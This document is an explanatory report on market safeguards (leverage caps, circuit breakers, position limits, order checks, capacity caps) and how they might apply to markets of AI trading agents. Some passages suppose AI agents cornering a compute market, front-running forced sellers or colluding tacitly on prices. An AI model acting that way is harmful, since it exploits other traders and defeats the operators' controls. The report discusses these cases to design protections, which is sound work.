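At a leverage of 8 and a maintenance margin of 5%, the buffer is 7.9%. Raising the margin to 10% cuts the buffer to 2.8%, the same as a leverage of about 13 would give with a 5% margin. In Novotny's simulations, the buffer largely determined when a crisis began, so a stricter margin could destabilize the market as much as more borrowing could.

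Leverage did no harm when other traders placed their orders around the fundamental value. Even at a leverage of 8, no borrower had to sell. Novotny then had the other traders place their orders around the current price, with 30% of incoming orders following the recent trend. Under these conditions, the same leverage increased the share of time with no buy orders or no sell orders waiting by 44 percentage points.

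### Choosing a limit that does not force sales

If an AI agent cannot borrow or sell short, a fixed budget or a cap on units never forces it to sell, because neither limit needs to tighten when prices fall. A budget that shrinks after losses would bring back forced sales even without debt, and so would a stop-loss order.

Where agents do borrow, the simulations support a low, fixed leverage cap. Limits that tighten with volatility can reduce defaults when leverage is low, but tend to increase them when leverage is high, which is when protection matters most. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) describes a similar result for banks with overlapping investments. Selling early to return to a leverage target made the banking system less stable than waiting until a bank was insolvent, and more aggressive selling reduced stability further.

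A platform could use two thresholds, one at which an agent must stop buying and a higher one at which it must start selling. This would give agents some of the slack that helped in Paulin and colleagues' simulations. But the lender would face a larger loss if the price kept falling, and the agents would have more to sell if they reached the second threshold. None of these studies tested such a rule on AI agents.

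The simulated traders follow fixed rules and never learn about one another's limits. A capable AI agent might notice that others are close to their caps and sell first, which would start the spiral sooner. It might instead hold cash to buy from forced sellers, which could end the spiral. Gemini-3-Flash learned to predict the other agents' forecasts in Saxena and colleagues' market, so some models may be able to anticipate other traders in this way.

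Most of the borrowers in these models also have a good idea of what the asset is worth, and would buy during a crash if their limits allowed it. Language-model agents that expect a falling price to keep falling might sell even when no limit forces them to. A cap on units would not stop those sales, and the agents might not buy even with a larger budget.

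## Price limits and trading halts

A cap on each agent's money or holdings won't stop many agents from selling at once. Exchanges therefore also have rules that apply to the whole market. A price limit bars orders priced too far from a recent reference price, while a circuit breaker halts trading for a time after a large price move.

*On Commodity Price Limits* (Janardanan, Qiao and Rouwenhorst, 2017) gives the price limit for soybean futures as $0.70 a bushel. If the price closed at $8.00 yesterday, the futures can trade only between $7.30 and $8.70 today. If nobody will sell for $8.70 or less, trading stops until somebody will.

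American stock exchanges use both kinds of rule. The table follows *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide on the US government site Investor.gov.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, level 2 | Index falls 13% | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, level 3 | Index falls 20% | Market closes for the day |
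| Single stock | Price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | 5-minute pause |

The first two levels do not apply from 3:25 p.m. A single stock's band is centred on its average price over the previous five minutes. The band usually extends 5% either way for large companies and 10% for others, and is wider for very cheap shares.

Exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell more than 20% in a day. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that the halts took effect on only one day before 2020, in October 1997. They therefore did not stop trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Conversation's *Should Trump shut down the stock market?* attributes that crash to a single algorithmic trade and puts the Dow's fall at 1,000 points, or about $1 trillion of market value.

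The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved trial halts for single stocks the next month. It approved the current price bands on 31 May 2012, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. The bands block trades at abnormal prices. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* explains that the SEC kept the five-minute pause for price moves that have a real cause.

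Price limits and trading halts protect an agent's owner much less than a budget does. An agent with $2,000 in shares that follow the index has lost $140 before the first market-wide halt begins. It can't sell during the halt, and the price may fall further afterwards. But the exchange can enforce these rules without knowing how many agents are trading, who owns them or which models they run. If hundreds of agents cause a crash while staying within their own limits, the halt still applies to all of them.

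The rules also do little about bubbles. The market-wide halts apply only to falls, so they don't slow a bubble as it grows. Traders in the standard laboratory market often overpay at a price that stays flat and so would never reach a price limit. A steady high price set by colluding sellers wouldn't reach one either.

### The case for a pause and the magnet effect

One argument for halts is that they give buyers time to see how many people want to sell and to return with offers. *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 1999) summarises a 1991 model by Greenwald and Stein in which buyers hold back during a rush of orders because they don't know what price they will end up paying. A halt also gives a firm time to find a faulty program and switch it off.

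Winkelmann (2025) found that S&P 500 futures systematically overshoot after breaking news, but warned that simple halt rules prevent prices from immediately reflecting real changes in value.

The main objection, which Subrahmanyam made in 1994, is that traders who expect a halt may hurry to trade before it starts. Large traders normally spread their orders over time, because one big order moves the price against them. If they expect a halt, they trade sooner, which can push the price toward the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

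*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) showed that a magnet effect can arise even when nobody has private information and no trader is big enough to move the price. In its model, two kinds of investor disagree about how fast dividends will grow, and the optimists borrow to buy extra shares. While the market is open, they can stay solvent by selling some shares whenever the price drops. A halt in the model lasts until the end of trading, so optimists who still have debts when it begins could be ruined.

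The optimists have to pay off their loans before the halt, and the pessimists must be willing to hold the shares the optimists sell. Suppose the optimists value a share at 110 and own 90% of the wealth, while the pessimists value it at 90. Without a circuit breaker, the price is roughly the average weighted by wealth, or 108. When the market closes, the price has to be 90. If each side owned half the wealth, the price would start at about 100 and fall by about 10 instead of 18. The circuit breaker is therefore most disruptive when pessimists hold only a small part of the wealth.

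Investors in the model foresee the halt and its effects, so they start selling before the price reaches the threshold. The circuit breaker makes very large price swings within a day less likely, because trading stops, but it makes medium-sized swings more likely. An exchange that chose its threshold using price records from before the rule existed would underestimate how often trading would halt.

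The final version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) is less negative about halts. It finds that they can make investors better or worse off overall. Halts do harm by preventing investors from sharing risk, but can help by stopping them from speculating on irrational beliefs.

The researchers also examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports that volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a threshold, and that volatility rose faster the closer it got. A market near a threshold has just fallen a long way and would probably be volatile even without a circuit breaker, so this faster rise is better evidence for the model than the increase alone.

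Triggering halts on volatility rather than price might weaken the magnet effect. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, volatility-based halts do less harm than price-based ones.

### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day, and Chen and colleagues note that it reached the second only seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day, on its fourth day in force.

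The design gave investors a good reason to sell quickly, because once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of about two percentage points would close the market for the day. In the United States, the gap between the first two thresholds is six points, and the second leads only to another 15-minute halt. Chen argues that China also needed a wider first threshold because its share prices are normally more volatile.

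Nobody can tell how far Chinese prices would have fallen without the circuit breaker. Data from the country's index futures partly support a magnet effect. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* reports that sudden price jumps became more likely as a halt approached, and that these jumps made a halt more likely. Neither volatility nor the chance of a price fall increased as a halt approached.

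The American circuit breaker halted trading four times in ten days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Markets Media, research by the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before these halts, the opposite of a magnet effect, and that selling pressure eased after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also found that the halts helped overall. Volatility rose immediately after the market reopened, but so did purchases of the worst-hit shares.

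These favourable results come from four halts in one crisis, and the federation represents the exchanges that operate the halts. Chen saw no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning before the halts and thinks it would probably have coped without them. Still, the market didn't fall to the next threshold after any of the four halts, whereas China's did both times.

### Halts and price limits in the laboratory

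Ackert and colleagues tested whether it matters if a halt is temporary. They ran nine markets, each with eight students who traded certificates that paid three dividends, one at the end of each three-minute trading period. In the second period, two traders received private information about the remaining dividends.

After each trade, the researchers compared the price with a reference price. A gap between 5% and 10% had a 50% chance of triggering a halt, and a larger gap had a 90% chance. A halt stopped trading for the rest of the period in three markets and for 30 seconds in another three. The last three markets had no halts.

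| | Closure for the period | 30-second halt | No halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time open (seconds) | 88 | 160 | 180 |
| Trades per period | 2.8 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Average trades per 100 seconds open | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The threat of closure made students trade faster, while the threat of a short halt had no such effect. The result held when the researchers counted only trades before the first halt, which matters because a market that closes just after a burst of trading will show a high trading rate even if the threat has no effect. In a questionnaire, students who faced closure often said they had rushed. Most who faced short halts reported little effect, and several said the halts gave them time to think.

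Private information affected the accuracy of prices more than trading speed did. In the last three of the six rounds, prices were about 12% away from fundamental value when two traders knew more than the others, and 4% to 5% away when nobody did. Faster trading did not make prices significantly less accurate.

Halts may have slowed the spread of that information. In the second period, the last price was consistent with the private information in 17 of 18 cases without halts, 14 of 18 with short halts and 12 of 18 with closures. Differences like these would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The experiment can't show how halts affect bubbles, since none formed in its three-period markets. Ackert and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which limits on price changes failed to prevent bubbles.

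Whether a trading halt helps may depend on what traders can learn during it. *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers*, by Magnani and Munro, describes participants who feared they would suddenly need cash and who received news about the true state of the market over time. Halts could improve their outcomes when the news was reliable, but could backfire when it was unreliable.

*Do regulations work?* (Bao, Kalayci and colleagues, 2020) tested price limits and the "t + 1" rule, which bars traders from reselling shares on the day they buy them. When fundamental value was constant, both rules lowered prices and reduced mispricing among inexperienced traders. An earlier version of the study, *Regulating Bubbles Away?* (Bao, Kalayci and colleagues, 2018), also reports that the rules hindered price adjustments once traders had gained experience.

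When fundamental value changed at random, the published study found no evidence that either rule reduced mispricing. The earlier version had reported that the rules always increased mispricing. When the price reached its limit, it became more likely to keep moving in the same direction. Real assets change in value unpredictably, so the results under random changes are more relevant to most markets than those under a constant value.

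### Speculators after a price limit

Commodity futures provide far more data on price limits than stock markets do on halts. Janardanan, Qiao and Rouwenhorst (2019), in *On commodity price limits*, studied more than 5,000 cases over 25 years in which one of 12 commodities reached its daily limit. After a price reached its upper or lower limit, speculators kept their bets on a further move in the same direction and cut their bets on a reversal, so their net positions shifted further in the direction the price had just moved. If limits restrained speculators, one would expect them to cut their bets on a further move.

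The 2017 version covers 4,456 cases in nine commodities and compares them with days when the price moved at least 90% of the way to its limit but did not reach it.

| | Average price change the next day | Change in speculators' net holdings |
|---|---|---|
| **Reached upper limit** | +0.62% | +0.7 points |
| **Nearly reached upper limit** | −0.01% | +1.2 points |
| **Reached lower limit** | −0.63% | −1.2 points |
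| **Nearly reached lower limit** | −0.09% | −1.4 points |

Net holdings are bets on a rise minus bets on a fall, as a percentage of all open contracts. Speculators followed the price in all four cases, but slightly less after it reached a limit, so limits may have restrained them a little. The holdings data are weekly, so they don't show what speculators did in the hours around a limit.

The price changes suggest that limits mostly delay moves that would have happened anyway. If news raises the value of lean hogs from $30 to $34 and the daily limit is $3, the price rises to $33 on the first day and $34 on the second. When a price comes close to its limit without reaching it, it has already adjusted fully, so on average it hardly changes the next day. Janardanan and colleagues found that prices did not fall back in the following days. They also found that commodities tended to reach their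 limits when inventories were low, which is a real reason for prices to be volatile.

Some trading moved from futures to options, which had no price limits. When a futures price reached its limit, option prices that day helped predict where the futures price would open the next morning. An AI agent with access to several markets could switch in the same way, so a limit in only one market may achieve little.

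### Faulty orders in a simulated market

Price limits and halts should be most useful when the price has no good reason to move. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) simulated 1,000 agents trading a share with a fundamental value of 10,000. The agents based their orders on that value, the recent price trend and chance. During a period of 30,000 orders, each order had a 15% chance of becoming a sale at the best available price. Agents that saw the price fall far enough also began placing stop-loss orders.

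Both rules compared the price with the price a set number of orders earlier, a number called the window. The price limit moved any order outside the permitted range to the edge of that range. The circuit breaker stopped agents from placing or cancelling orders for a time once the price left the range. The table shows the average fall in price over 100 runs when the range ran from 100 below the earlier price to 100 above it.

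| Window (orders) | Price limit | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,222 |
| 2,000 | 1,296 | 869 |
| 5,000 | 612 | 520 |
| 10,000 | 315 | 315 |
| 20,000 | 209 | 208 |

When the rules were too loose to have any effect, the price fell by 2,054. A range of 100 with a window of 10,000 lets the price fall by about 100 every 10,000 orders, or about 300 while the faulty orders last, which is close to the simulated 315. A window of 1,000 lets it fall by 100 every 1,000 orders. Without any rule, the price fell by only about 52 per 1,000 orders on average, so this limit barely restrained it.

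The circuit breaker did better with short windows partly because of how unfilled orders accumulated. Under the price limit, sell orders pile up at the lowest permitted price. Agents' orders expire after 10,000 steps. If the window is shorter than that, the permitted range moves down before the old orders expire, and new ones pile up at the lower price. Buyers must fill all of these orders before the price can recover. In one price-limit run with a range of 20 and a window of 2,000 steps, 1,255 sell orders were waiting within about 100 of the market price when the faulty orders ended, compared with at most 250 under the circuit breaker.

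To test this explanation, Mizuta and Yagi tried a price limit that cancelled orders outside the range instead of moving them to its edge. With a range of 20 and a window of 2,000, this reduced the gap between the two rules from 95 to 3. With a range of 100 and a window of 1,000, it reduced the gap only from 778 to 418, so something besides the waiting orders must also have favoured the circuit breaker. Mizuta and Yagi point out that cancelling orders wouldn't help in a real market, because traders would place their orders at the edge of the range themselves.

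At some settings the price limit made the price fall slightly further. With a range of 200 and a window of 1,000, the price fell by 2,194, more than when the rules had no effect.

The model may make circuit breakers look more effective than they are. Its faulty orders stop at a fixed time even if trading is halted, so each halt prevents some of them, whereas a real fault lasts until somebody fixes it. The model's agents also never hurry to sell before a halt, so a magnet effect cannot occur. Mizuta and Yagi caution that the results might differ if the price fell for a good reason, or if the rule applied to a whole index.

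### Halts among AI agents

Wang and Saxena's simulation, in which automatic halts stopped crashes, also left out the magnet effect, because its agents sold with fixed probabilities and could not react to an approaching halt. A real AI agent could look up the exchange's published thresholds and calculate how close the market was to them. No published experiment appears to have tested whether language-model agents would then rush to sell.

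A trading halt is useful only if something changes before trading resumes. People may calm down in 15 minutes, but a language model given the same headline and instructions will probably make the same decision again. A halt could still help if the headline turned out to be false, other buyers arrived or the agents' owners stepped in. However, five minutes may be too short for an owner to notice the problem and work out what went wrong.

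After a market-wide halt, the operator of a market for AI agents could require owners to respond before their agents resume trading. The halt would then serve as a check on each agent, but it could also keep out agents that would have bought. If the operator uses ordinary halts, the evidence from students and from China favours short halts with a wide gap before the next threshold, rather than closing the market for the day.

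## Position limits and order checks on real exchanges

Position limits on futures restrict each trader separately, unlike price limits and trading halts, which restrict everyone in a market at once. US law has authorised position limits since 1936. Federal limits are supposed to prevent "excessive speculation" that causes sudden or unreasonable price changes. Exchanges must also have their own limits or similar controls to reduce the threat of manipulation, especially in the month when sellers deliver the commodity. Most research tests whether limits steady prices in general, but the better argument for them is that they help prevent manipulation.

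### How a corner works

A futures contract commits the seller to deliver a fixed amount of a commodity in a set month, at a price agreed in advance. Most traders never deliver or receive anything, because they close their positions earlier by making the opposite trade. Their contracts can therefore cover far more of the commodity than the approved warehouses hold. A trader who controls the supply can exploit this by cornering the market.

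Suppose the warehouses hold 1,000 tonnes of a metal that normally sells for $100 a tonne, and each contract covers one tonne. One trader buys 1,500 contracts at $100 each, keeps them until the delivery month and demands the metal. The sellers deliver all 1,000 tonnes. They can get out of the other 500 contracts only by buying them back from the same trader, who charges $200 each and makes 500 × $100 = $50,000. The trader must then sell the 1,000 tonnes, which cost $100,000. If they sell for $80 a tonne, the trader loses $20,000 on them, which leaves a total profit of $30,000.

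A cap on the trader's money would prevent this only if it were too low to pay for the metal. A position limit restricts how much of the supply the trader can claim. If no trader may hold contracts for more than 25% of the deliverable supply, this trader can hold at most 250 contracts, and the sellers can fulfill them with 750 tonnes to spare. Five traders with 250 contracts each could still corner the market by acting together, so the limit also needs a rule for adding up the positions of linked accounts.

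### The current US rule

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American futures markets. Its 2021 rule, *Position Limits for Derivatives*, sets the current limits for futures on 25 physical commodities. The strictest limits apply in the spot month, the last month before a contract expires. The CFTC sets these limits at or below 25% of the estimated deliverable supply. In other months, federal limits cover only nine farm contracts, and exchanges set their own controls for the rest. A CFTC web page, also titled *Position Limits for Derivatives*, lists the levels.

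| Futures contract | Limit in spot month (contracts) | Federal limit in other months |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 1,200 | 57,800 |
| Soybeans | 1,200 | 27,300 |
| Chicago wheat | 1,200 | 19,300 |
| Crude oil | 6,000, falling to 4,000 | None |
| Gold | 6,000 | None |
| Palladium | 50 | None |

The limit for corn is 48 times as high outside the spot month, when sellers still have time to bring in more grain. These higher limits generally follow a formula based on open interest, the number of contracts outstanding:

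limit = 10% of the first 50,000 contracts + 2.5% of the rest

With 450,000 contracts outstanding, the limit is 5,000 + 10,000 = 15,000 contracts, or 3.3% of the market.

The usual spot-month limit for natural gas is 2,000 contracts, but a trader who holds no contracts that lead to delivery may hold up to 10,000 cash-settled contracts on each exchange. This exception is consistent with the concern about cornering, because a cash-settled contract gives its holder no claim on the gas.

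Exchanges can also set accountability levels, which are less strict than limits. A trader who wants to go above one must give the exchange information about the position, and the exchange can order the trader to stop adding to it or to reduce it.

The limits apply to speculators. A business can exceed them with a bona fide hedge, a futures position that offsets a price risk in its dealings in the physical commodity. A merchant who stores 10 million bushels of corn can sell 2,000 contracts of 5,000 bushels each, well above the spot-month limit, because if the price falls, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the grain. The business needs only the exchange's permission for common kinds of hedge, but the CFTC has ten business days to overrule the exchange on unusual ones. A business with a sudden need can exceed the limit first and apply within five business days.

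Traders can also ask to exceed a limit so they can take over the positions of someone close to default. The permanent cap in Lugovskyy and colleagues' laboratory markets had no exception for buyers when prices fell too low.

The CFTC adds together all the positions that one person controls, to stop traders from avoiding limits by splitting a position between accounts. CME Group's *Position Limits*, a page from a U.S. futures exchange operator, explains that this total also includes positions in any account in which the person has a stake of 10% or more. The CFTC has long combined the positions of people who act together under an "express or implied agreement" as well. FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by the futures industry's trade association, adds that a person must combine accounts with substantially identical trading strategies. A parent company can leave out a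 subsidiary's positions if the two trade independently, with separately developed trading systems, no knowledge of each other's trades and no shared staff who control trading.

The CFTC enforces this rule less strictly than its text suggests. Since 2017 its staff have promised not to take action over some of the requirements, and in July 2025 they extended that promise until the agency adopts a new rule. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) confirms that traders don't submit the reports the written rule requires. According to the National Law Review, the 2019 version of the promise also limited the identical-strategies test to people who deliberately use several accounts to get around a limit. That test would not cover owners whose AI agents happened to run the same strategy.

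A trader who breaks a limit is liable whatever the reason. Recent penalties listed by FIA range from $3,000 for requesting a hedge exemption late to $1.5 million for a company that exceeded a limit of 2,000 contracts and had no adequate system to warn of a breach. Strict liability would suit AI agents because a regulator wouldn't have to establish why an agent had built up a position.

The CFTC may loosen position limits. Hagstrom (2026), in *CFTC Chair Signals Deregulatory Shift*, reports that in July 2026 the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, named position limits among the rules that had burdened farmers and called many of those rules unnecessary. But the law firm Dechert's summary of the planned changes that matter most to asset managers, *CFTC Publishes its 2026 Regulatory Priorities Agenda* (2026), lists no changes to position limits.

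### Evidence on volatility and price discovery

The effect of limits on prices became a legal question in September 2012, when a federal judge struck down an earlier version of the rule. Till (2013) explains in *An Update on the Debate over Commodity Futures Position Limits* that the CFTC had not first found the limits necessary, although regulators had done so for previous limits. The 2021 rule includes such a finding for each of the 25 commodities.

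In 2005, regulators raised the limits on speculators' holdings of corn, soybean and wheat futures at the Chicago Board of Trade, and open interest rose sharply from late that year. The higher limits probably allowed some of the new speculation, although part of it would have come anyway through hedge exemptions. The change provides a rough test of whether the old limits had been holding back destabilising speculators. If they had, prices should have become more volatile, but volatility did not change much.

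Wheat futures did develop a different problem. A futures price should match the commodity's actual price at delivery, but in wheat a gap between the two persisted and grew. Corn and soybean futures also had their limits raised but had this problem only to some extent, so the terms of the wheat contract are a more likely cause than the higher limits.

CFTC economists reached a similar conclusion in an August 2009 memorandum, which Till quotes. They found little evidence in energy or farm markets that volatility responded when a limit's level changed, or when an accountability level replaced a limit. A limit that few traders had reached would make little difference either way, so these results may reflect how loose the limits were more than how a tight limit would affect volatility.

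Limits could also affect price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices. Chang, Gau and colleagues (2013), in *The effectiveness of position limits*, studied euro and yen futures. Speculators improved price discovery as long as they held less than about 20% of open interest in euro futures and 16.3% in yen futures. Hedgers slowed it however much they traded, probably because they trade to reduce risk and seldom have new information.

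These thresholds don't translate into a position limit because they describe all speculators' combined share. Fifty speculators with 1% each would hold half the market, far above either threshold, though none would be unusually large. A cap on each trader would restrain the group only if the number of traders stayed fixed, as with the cash caps in the laboratory markets.

After grain prices reached record highs in 2007 and 2008, many people blamed index funds, which buy futures on a basket of commodities and hold them as a long-term investment. Sanders and Irwin (2014), in *The ‘Necessity’ of New Position Limits in Agricultural Futures Markets*, obtained one large fund's positions in 13 farm markets on 1,176 days between October 2007 and May 2012. They found no link between the fund's trades and market returns. When the fund moved its holdings from an expiring contract to a later one, the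 gap between the two prices moved in the opposite direction from what its trades would be expected to cause. They concluded that new limits on speculation in farm futures are unnecessary.

That conclusion goes further than their data. In 2011 the fund held an average of 2.7% of open interest, and on days when its position changed, the change averaged only 0.1% of daily trading volume. Its corn position averaged about 22,500 contracts, well below the current limit of 57,800. The study is good evidence that steady buying on this scale doesn't drive prices, but it can't show what happens when one trader holds enough to corner a market.

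In 2016 the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee published a draft review, by CFTC economists, of the research on position limits, which the agency had declined to release. The review (Conaway, 2016, *Statement on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Position Limits Literature Review*) calls the evidence inconclusive and rejects claims by either side that the matter is settled. Many of the studies test whether changes in speculators' positions help predict later changes in price. Most of these find no harm, but their results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test, and some may miss effects during a financial crisis. Other studies find that prices and speculators' holdings move together, which could happen because the wider economy affects both.

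The economists also found few convincing studies of position limits themselves. Researchers have mostly studied speculation and then inferred what a limit would do.

### Rare corners and everyday liquidity

Supporters of limits can accept nearly all of these results. Corners are rare and short, so they barely affect averages. If a corner doubles the price for five of the 2,500 trading days in a decade, it raises the average price by only 0.2%, but it could ruin the sellers caught in it. The lack of corners in recent data might even mean that the limits work. A limit also lets a regulator act before anyone has manipulated the price, without having to prove the trader's intent.

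Writing for the advocacy group Better Markets, Dumas (2025) argues in *Consumer Protection Position Limits* that without limits, financial firms could hoard contracts and create artificial shortages of food and fuel. But Dumas also complains that the CFTC has never published a legally required report on the effects of the 2021 limits, which leaves it unclear whether they work. Without such a report, the argument based on how rare corners are is hard to test, because we would expect a calm market whether the limits worked or were unnecessary.

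Critics reply that limits address a harm nobody has shown to exist. Till quotes Michael Dunn, a former CFTC commissioner, who feared that limits on energy futures were at best "a cure for a disease that does not exist". Critics also argue that limits reduce liquidity. Speculators take on price risk that farmers and merchants want to avoid, and with fewer speculators, a merchant may have to accept a worse price for a hedge. The merchant then stores less grain, so the market has a smaller reserve when a harvest fails, and prices rise further. Till cites David Jacks's research on the years 1854 to 1990, which generally found that commodity prices were more volatile without a futures market.

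Jacks's result offers the critics only weak support, however, because banning futures is a much bigger step than capping the largest positions. The extra speculation after 2005 did not noticeably calm grain prices, though we would expect it to have done so if the old limits had been keeping useful traders out. Till also cautions against calling the existing farm limits a particularly heavy burden.

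The case for position limits is strongest in the spot month, when one trader can demand more than sellers can deliver. In other months, the evidence gives little reason to expect tighter limits to steady prices or looser ones to destabilize them.

AI agents could corner a market in the same way. In a small market for computing time, an agent told to maximise profit could buy most of next Tuesday's supply and resell it at a high price to agents with urgent jobs. Limiting each agent to 25% of that supply would prevent any one agent from doing this, regardless of its motive.

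### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

Order limits address faulty trading more directly than position limits do. In the United States, the SEC requires them under its market access rule, adopted in 2010 and effective in 2011. The law firm WilmerHale explains that brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls against mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds.

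A capital threshold is a budget limit that software checks before accepting each order. Suppose a firm sets a threshold of $10 million and has already committed $9.8 million. An order for $150,000 goes through, but a further order for $100,000 does not, because it would bring the total to $10.05 million. A separate check for duplicate orders can block an order even if it is within the threshold.

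The rule is meant to protect not only the broker but also other traders and the stability of the financial system, according to its stated purpose, quoted by Seward & Kissel, another law firm. The firm also notes that the SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, an American broker whose software malfunctioned on 1 August 2012.

### The Knight Capital loss

That morning, Knight's automated router was processing 212 small customer orders. CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports that, because of a coding defect, the router could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the router traded more than 397 million shares within 45 minutes, in over 4 million trades across 154 stocks.

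Courthouse News reports that when Knight stopped the orders, it had a net holding of about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the firm nearly went bankrupt.

The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a cap on order size would have let nearly all of them through, much as a check on each payment misses a spending loop. A cap on the holding in each stock might not have helped much either. The $3.5 billion was spread over 80 stocks, an average of $44 million each, so a cap of $50 million per stock could have allowed most of it.

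Knight needed a check that compared the orders leaving its router with those coming in, which Finance Magnates lists among the controls the SEC found missing. On average, the router traded about 700 shares a second for each customer order. If a customer had ordered 500 shares and the check had allowed up to ten times that amount, the check would have stopped the router after about seven seconds.

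A firm-wide capital threshold would have taken longer to act, but it would also catch faults nobody anticipated. If the $3.5 billion had built up evenly, at about $78 million a minute, a $200 million threshold would have stopped the router in under three minutes. If the loss had grown in proportion, it would have been about $26 million by then.

Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the tool was not connected to order entry, so orders continued after the firm had passed its thresholds. Knight had also failed to link the account that received the trades to its automated controls on total exposure, so those controls did not count the account's positions.

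Knight's staff could have found the fault before trading began. The SEC found that an internal system had sent a group of them 97 emails that morning that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the market opened, the router kept sending orders while technicians looked for the cause. An automatic stop would have let them investigate without the router adding to the loss.

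Such a stop would have protected other traders as well as Knight, because the unwanted orders harmed both. Unlike a leverage cap, a check that blocks new orders doesn't force a sale, but the firm still has to decide what to do with the shares it has already bought.

Knight's router followed fixed code, but an AI agent stuck in a loop could send small orders just as quickly. A capital threshold would work the same way for an agent, provided that separate software enforces it. Comparing orders with instructions would be harder, because Knight's customers had asked for specific numbers of shares, while someone who tells an agent to invest in promising companies gives no number. The owner could instead approve a plan that sets a maximum for each stock, and the software could block any order that exceeds it.

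## Capacity limits, collusion and price wars among sellers

For an agent that sells, the closest thing to a position limit is a capacity limit, a cap on how much it can supply. An owner may impose one unintentionally by limiting the agent's budget. An agent with $200 to spend on stock that costs $2 a unit can sell at most 100 units before it restocks. Scarcity raises prices, but capacity limits can also make tacit collusion harder to sustain, because collusion depends on the threat of a price war and sellers with little stock can't fight much of one.

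### Capacity and the threat of a price war

Sellers can collude when each expects to earn more by keeping its price high than by undercutting the others once and then facing a price war. Knittel and Lepore (2006) explain in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* that capacity affects both the gain from undercutting and the loss from the price war. A seller with little stock gains less from a price cut because it can't serve many extra buyers. If its rivals also have little stock, the price war hurts it less because they can't take many of its buyers.

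Suppose two sellers with no costs face 100 buyers, who each want one unit and will pay up to 10. Each seller can supply k units per period, where k is between 50 and 100. If both charge 10, they share the buyers and earn 500 each per period. A seller that charges slightly less sells all its units and earns almost 10 × k, but only once, because the two then compete. When they compete, each can still earn at least 10 × (100 − k) per period by charging 10 to the buyers its rival can't supply, and in equilibrium each earns exactly this on average.

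| Capacity of each seller | Profit from undercutting once | Profit per period under competition | Gain now, and loss in each later period | Average price under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 600 | 400 | 100 | 8 |
| 75 | 750 | 250 | 250 | 5 |
| 90 | 900 | 100 | 400 | 2 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Undercutting gains the seller 10k − 500 now and costs it 500 − 10(100 − k), which is also 10k − 500, in every later period. A smaller capacity k shrinks the gain and the loss equally, so the decision depends only on how much the seller values future profit. If it values next period's profit at a fraction w of this period's, the later losses add up to w + w² + w³ + …, or w / (1 − w), times the gain. They are at least as large as the gain when w is at least one half, so collusion holds for those values of w, whatever k is.

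The cap changes what buyers pay when sellers compete. At a capacity of 50, neither seller could serve any of the other's buyers, so both charge the monopoly price of 10 without needing to collude.

In this example, buyers purchase the same amount at any price up to 10. *Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* (Brock and Scheinkman, 1981) studies the more usual case, where higher prices reduce sales, and shows that a tight cap can make collusion harder. Suppose two sellers with no costs can together sell 100 − p units at a price of p. The monopoly price is 50, at which each sells 25 units and earns 1,250. If each can supply only 26 units, a seller who undercuts sells one more unit and gains about 50. In the price war that follows, both sell all 26 units at a price of 48 and earn 1,248 each. Undercutting therefore loses a seller only 2 in each later period, so collusion holds only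 if w is at least 0.96. However, buyers would gain little if this cartel ended, since the price would fall only from 50 to 48.

A looser cap has more effect on both prices. If each seller can supply 33 units and w is 0.7, the highest price that the threat of competition can sustain is about 46, down from 50 with unlimited capacity, but the competitive price rises from 0 to 34. An operator who wanted a lower average price would have to be about 90% sure that the sellers would collude before imposing this cap.

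Brock and Scheinkman also found that adding sellers of a fixed size can make collusion easier at first and then harder. Each new seller adds capacity, which makes a price war more damaging. But as the number of sellers grows, each one's share of the collusive profit shrinks and undercutting becomes more tempting. A platform that caps each agent and then admits more agents could therefore make collusion easier for a while.

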